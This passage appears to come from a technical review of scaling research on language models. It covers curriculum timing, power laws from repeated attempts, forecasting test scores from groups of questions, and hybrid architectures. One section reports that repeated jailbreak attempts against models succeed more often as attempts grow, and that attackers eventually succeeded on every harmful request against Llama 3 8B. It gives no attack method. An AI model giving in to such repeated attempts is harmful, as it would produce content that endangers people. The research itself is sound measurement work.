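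They then sorted a new pool of problems by when a reference network learned them. One group contained problems learned before step 5,000, another contained problems still unlearned at step 400,000, and 100 bins of equal width covered the steps in between. They resumed training from three checkpoints, for 10,000 steps each, with different mixes of these problems.

To find out which problems the network could do without, Wang and colleagues replaced the answers to 5% of the data with random wrong ones. Wrong answers to the unlearned problems barely changed the validation loss. Wrong answers to the early problems made the network forget some of what it had learned, so its loss rose, but the loss then fell at about the same rate as before. They conclude that problems far beyond the network's current stage are no more informative than noise. However, the test lasted only 10,000 steps, or 2.5%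 of the original run. If the network had been slowly building up to those problems while their loss stayed level, the wrong answers might have delayed it without any visible effect in that time.

Next, they moved 10 percentage points of the training data from the early problems to a single bin. The bins that helped most were always close to the point where training resumed. The last column below gives the speedup in reaching a target loss when the extra data came from a bin just after that point.

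| Training resumed at step | Most useful bins | Approximate learning times in those bins | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25–30 | 100,000–124,000 | 2.32 |
| 200,000 | 50–60 | 199,000–242,000 | 3.42 |
| 300,000 | 70–90 | 278,000–361,000 | 5.58 |

Bins far from the resume point made little difference, and some raised the loss slightly. A developer can therefore use learning times measured in one run to predict which data will help at a given stage of another run.

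Other accounts also predict that timing matters. In the quantization model, a skill that becomes twice as common takes half as long to learn. Suppose each length makes up a tenth of the data and all problems in a bin have the same length. Adding ten percentage points then doubles how common that length is. If training resumes at step 100,000, a problem that would have been learned at step 120,000 needs only 10,000 more steps, and any problem that would have been learned later is still unlearned when the experiment ends. This calculation gives nearly the same range of useful bins as the experiment, without assuming anything about the shape of the drops.

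The same calculation gives a speedup of at most 2, which is less than Wang and colleagues measured at any of the three points. Perhaps the problems in the best bins were more useful than others of the same length. Adding ordinary problems of that length instead would test this.

Wang and colleagues also asked whether the extra data made the drops come earlier or made them steeper. They compared test problems that the network learned both with and without the extra data. The network mostly learned these problems earlier with the extra data, and the shift was larger with ten extra points than with five. The height of the learning pulses did not change consistently. In the disagreement over pulse width, this result fits pulses of constant width better than Nam and colleagues' model, in which doubling how common a skill is makes its pulse twice as high and half as wide. The comparison isn't decisive,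 because it leaves out problems learned only with the extra data, and many of the problems it includes may not have been of the kind that became more common.

### Repeated attempts at the same problem

Researchers have to infer the shape of each part of a language model's loss from noisy measurements. But when a model makes many independent attempts at the same problem, the shape follows from probability. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially with $k$.

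Averages over many problems behave differently. Brown and colleagues gave language models repeated attempts at mathematics problems, and Hughes and colleagues repeatedly tried to get models to comply with harmful requests. Both groups found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. When the average success rate is close to 1, this quantity nearly equals the average failure rate. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how failure rates that fall exponentially on each problem can produce a power law when averaged.

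Take a test with 15 problems, where each harder group has a success rate ten times lower and half as many problems. The table gives the chance that every attempt has failed:

| Attempts | 8 problems at 30% | 4 problems at 3% | 2 problems at 0.3% | 1 problem at 0.03% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 97% | 99.7% | 99.97% | 83% |
| 10 | 3% | 74% | 97% | 99.7% | 41% |
| 100 | 0% | 5% | 74% | 97% | 18% |
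| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 74% | 6% |

At first, ten times as many attempts roughly halve the average. By 100 attempts the two easier groups contribute almost nothing, so the average depends on the few hard problems that remain. If the list of harder groups went on forever, the average would keep halving with each tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with exponent 0.3. Here the list ends, so the average starts to fall faster and reaches 0.3% at 10,000 attempts.

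After $k$ attempts, the unsolved problems are roughly those with a success rate below $1/k$, so the power law depends on how many problems have success rates close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average failure rate falls as $k^{-b}$ if the density of success rates $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ near zero. The converse is also true under mild conditions. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $b = 1$ and the average failure rate is exactly $1/(k+1)$.

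The average determines the distribution of hard problems here because each problem's curve is known. This kind of inference can't be made from a language model's aggregate loss, because nobody knows the shapes of the token curves in advance.

In the earlier data, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at the success rates of Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and of four other models on 159 harmful requests. The distributions had the required shape, close to a power law near zero, for every model except Llama 3 8B. This was also the only model whose average had fallen faster than a power law. Attackers had succeeded against it on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so no very hard requests remained to slow the fall.

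The distribution can also be used for forecasting. The usual method is to measure the average at several values of $k$ and fit a straight line on log-log axes. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and used it to calculate the average for any $k$. The main difficulty is that a problem attempted $n$ times will usually show no successes if its success rate is well below $1/n$. The exact rates of these problems are unknown, but the share of the test they make up is known, so the method chooses a distribution that puts that share of problems in the range too low to measure.

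On artificial data with a known exponent, the new method's relative error was about ten times smaller than that of the straight-line fit, and it needed 100 to 10,000 times less compute for the same accuracy. On the real data, where the true exponent is unknown, the two methods mostly agreed when both used all the attempts. The forecast still assumes that none of the problems the model hasn't been seen to solve are impossible for it. If some are, the average will eventually level off, rather than keep falling as the fitted distribution implies.

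Like the quantization model, this explanation assumes a distribution that itself needs explaining, in this case the distribution of difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that test designers include a range of difficulties, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a clean power law. They also suggest that pretraining loss could be a sum of terms that fall at different rates, with the slowest one dominating at large scale. They have not tested this, and the slowest term in their formula is already a power law, so the suggestion explains why a power law might emerge only at large scale but not where it comes from.

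### Forecasting test scores from groups of questions

Developers want to know how well a large model will do on a test before they train it. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) forecast the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight tests, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They made the forecasts from eight smaller models trained on the same kind of data.

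They had each small model answer every question 100 times and recorded the share of correct answers. This gives each question a list of success rates, one for each model size. They grouped questions with similar lists, so the groups reflect how performance improves with scale, whatever skill the questions need. For each group they fitted

$$y(C) = g + (1-g)\,e^{-aC^{-b}-c},$$

where $C$ is training compute, $g$ is the score from guessing and $c$ limits how high the score can go. The formula comes from assuming that the loss on the correct answer follows a power law plus a floor, and that the chance of giving that answer is $e^{-\text{loss}}$.

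The grouping matters because average loss doesn't determine average accuracy. If two questions both have a loss of 2 nats, the model answers each correctly 14% of the time. If their losses are 0.1 and 3.9 nats, the average loss is still 2, but the average accuracy is 46%. The formula is therefore accurate only for questions of similar difficulty.

Xu and colleagues extended the curves of the groups that improved steadily, averaged the results, and used a smooth function to convert this average into a score for the whole test. They compared the method with four others, one that forecasts scores from the training loss and three that fit a single curve to each test:

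| Method | Mean error (percentage points) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from training loss | 5.29 | 9.39 |
| Exponential curve for the whole test | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| Curve fitted to repeated-sampling success rates | 5.02 | 8.80 |
| Curve made of several power laws | 5.17 | 13.05 |
| Groups of similar questions | 1.55 | 2.68 |

Some of this accuracy may come from Qwen2-72B rather than from the small models. Xu and colleagues used results from Qwen2-72B, an existing model of nearly the same size as their target, to set the conversion to the whole test. The two models scored similarly, and copying Qwen2-72B's scores would have given a mean error of 2.6 points, lower than that of any of the four rival methods.

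The choice of clustering algorithm also made a large difference. With k-means clustering, which divides the questions into a preset number of groups, the full method had a mean error of 3.06 points, about the same as the exponential curve. A simpler version that used k-means but skipped the conversion step had a mean error of 2.24 points. With one target model and eight tests, differences of this size could partly be luck. Xu and colleagues also compared settings by their forecast accuracy on that same 70-billion-parameter model, so if they chose the final settings this way, the 1.55 is somewhat optimistic.

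The test on a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion active parameters was more independent, because it reused the groups made with the original small models. The mean error over seven tests rose to 3.11 points. The exponential curve had a higher mean error, 3.95, but its largest error was slightly smaller, 7.86 compared with 8.11.

The method cannot forecast when a model will first solve a kind of question that all smaller models fail. It sets those questions aside and assumes that scores on them rise along with the rest. The groups with usable curves covered 94% of the questions on one general-knowledge test, but only 53% of those in BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench. For the rest of BBH, the forecast came from the conversion function. That forecast was accurate for this model, but it would miss a sudden gain on those questions.

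Researchers can sometimes forecast a smooth total without separating its parts. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's research group Seed gave AI agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and tracked their best scores so far over time. Scores on single tasks rose irregularly, with long level stretches and sudden jumps, but the average over all tasks closely followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time. The fit improved as the average included more tasks. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average for the remaining 5.5 hours to within about one point. Several other S-shaped curves fitted the full results almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39, so the fit is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. A forecast from the parts has to be more accurate than one from the total alone to show that the split is useful.

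### Extending the quantization model to architectures

Researchers can also use the quantization model to predict the effects of changing the network itself. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to explain why a hybrid architecture might learn from less data than a transformer. Their hybrid replaces three quarters of the attention layers with recurrent layers, which read the text in order and update a fixed-size memory. These layers can track a variable through a long series of changes. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth can't do this for inputs of every length, though it can approximate the task on common inputs.

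Merrill and colleagues call a task expressible if the architecture can represent a full solution to it. They assume that a random share $\epsilon$ of the quanta are inexpressible, regardless of how common each one is. The network needs $T$ relevant tokens to learn an expressible quantum and a larger number, $T'$, to approximate an inexpressible one, perhaps because it has to memorise many cases separately. If both kinds reduce the loss equally once learned, the reducible loss after $D$ training tokens is

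$$L(D)-E \propto \left[(1-\epsilon)\,T^{a/(a+1)} + \epsilon\,T'^{\,a/(a+1)}\right]D^{-a/(a+1)}.$$

Each kind of quantum contributes a power law with the same exponent as before, so their sum has that exponent too. A more expressive architecture has a smaller $\epsilon$, which lowers the whole curve without changing its slope on log-log axes.

For example, if $a = 0.4$ and inexpressible quanta need ten times as much data as expressible ones, reducing their share from 20% to 10% lowers the reducible loss by about 8%. Because the exponent is small, the less expressive network would need a third more data to reach the same loss.

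Inexpressible quanta might also take up more parameters, so a more expressive network of the same size would have room for more quanta. If the network can never learn inexpressible quanta as well as expressible ones, the floor is also higher. The exponent stays the same in all these versions because $\epsilon$ is the same for common and rare quanta. If rare quanta were more often inexpressible, expressiveness could also change the exponent.

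The derivation shows that expressiveness could improve scaling, but it doesn't identify any inexpressible quanta in text or estimate $\epsilon$. Merrill and colleagues caution against taking the model's exponents and coefficients too literally.

### Measurements on the hybrid models

Merrill and colleagues trained transformers and hybrids at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters and recorded the loss at five amounts of data for each size. They fitted a formula with a floor, a power law in parameters and a power law in data, $B/D^\beta$. When they let all five constants vary, the uncertainties were too large to tell the architectures apart. When they fixed both exponents at 0.22, $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. With everything else equal, this 12% difference means the transformer needs about 1.8 times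 as much data to reach the same loss.

Fixing the exponents makes the comparison more precise, but it assumes that both architectures have the same exponents, which is part of what the theory predicts. It also sets the parameter exponent equal to the data exponent, which the quantization model rules out. When all the constants could vary, the projected saving in data grew from about 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. Most of that range is far above the sizes of the models in the fit. For $10^{22}$ operations of training compute, the hybrid's projected advantage was 0.042 nats, with a confidence interval from an advantage of 0.14 to a disadvantage of 0.06.

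A full-scale run gives more direct evidence. Merrill and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size. The training setups were similar but not identical. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer. The data saving therefore appears real, at least for this pair of models, but the comparison does not establish whether expressiveness causes it.

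The gain on general knowledge is hard to explain, because general knowledge doesn't obviously require tracking long series of changes. Merrill and colleagues suggest that a more expressive network uses fewer parameters on hard tasks and has more left for others. But they also think their measurements best fit a version of the model in which inexpressible quanta need more data but no extra parameters. In that version, making the network more expressive frees no parameters, so only tokens that depend on previously inexpressible quanta should improve. Either knowledge questions depend on those quanta in a way that isn't obvious, or this version of the model is incomplete.

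Another difficulty comes from hybrids with a simpler recurrent layer, which researchers think is less expressive. On an artificial test of tracking changes, these hybrids scored 36% at the greatest length, while the full version stayed close to perfect. Yet the two scaled almost equally well in ordinary language modelling, which Merrill and colleagues acknowledge may contradict their theory. The hybrids' advantage could come from some other property of the recurrent layers, such as more stable training, although even the simpler layer might express some tasks that transformers can't.

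All of these comparisons use aggregate losses and test scores. Comparing the two 7-billion-parameter models token by token would be a more direct test, because their training data is nearly the same. If expressiveness is the cause, the hybrid's advantage should be largest on tokens that depend on a long series of changes, such as the value of a variable late in a program. If the advantage is about the same on all kinds of tokens, something else is probably the cause.
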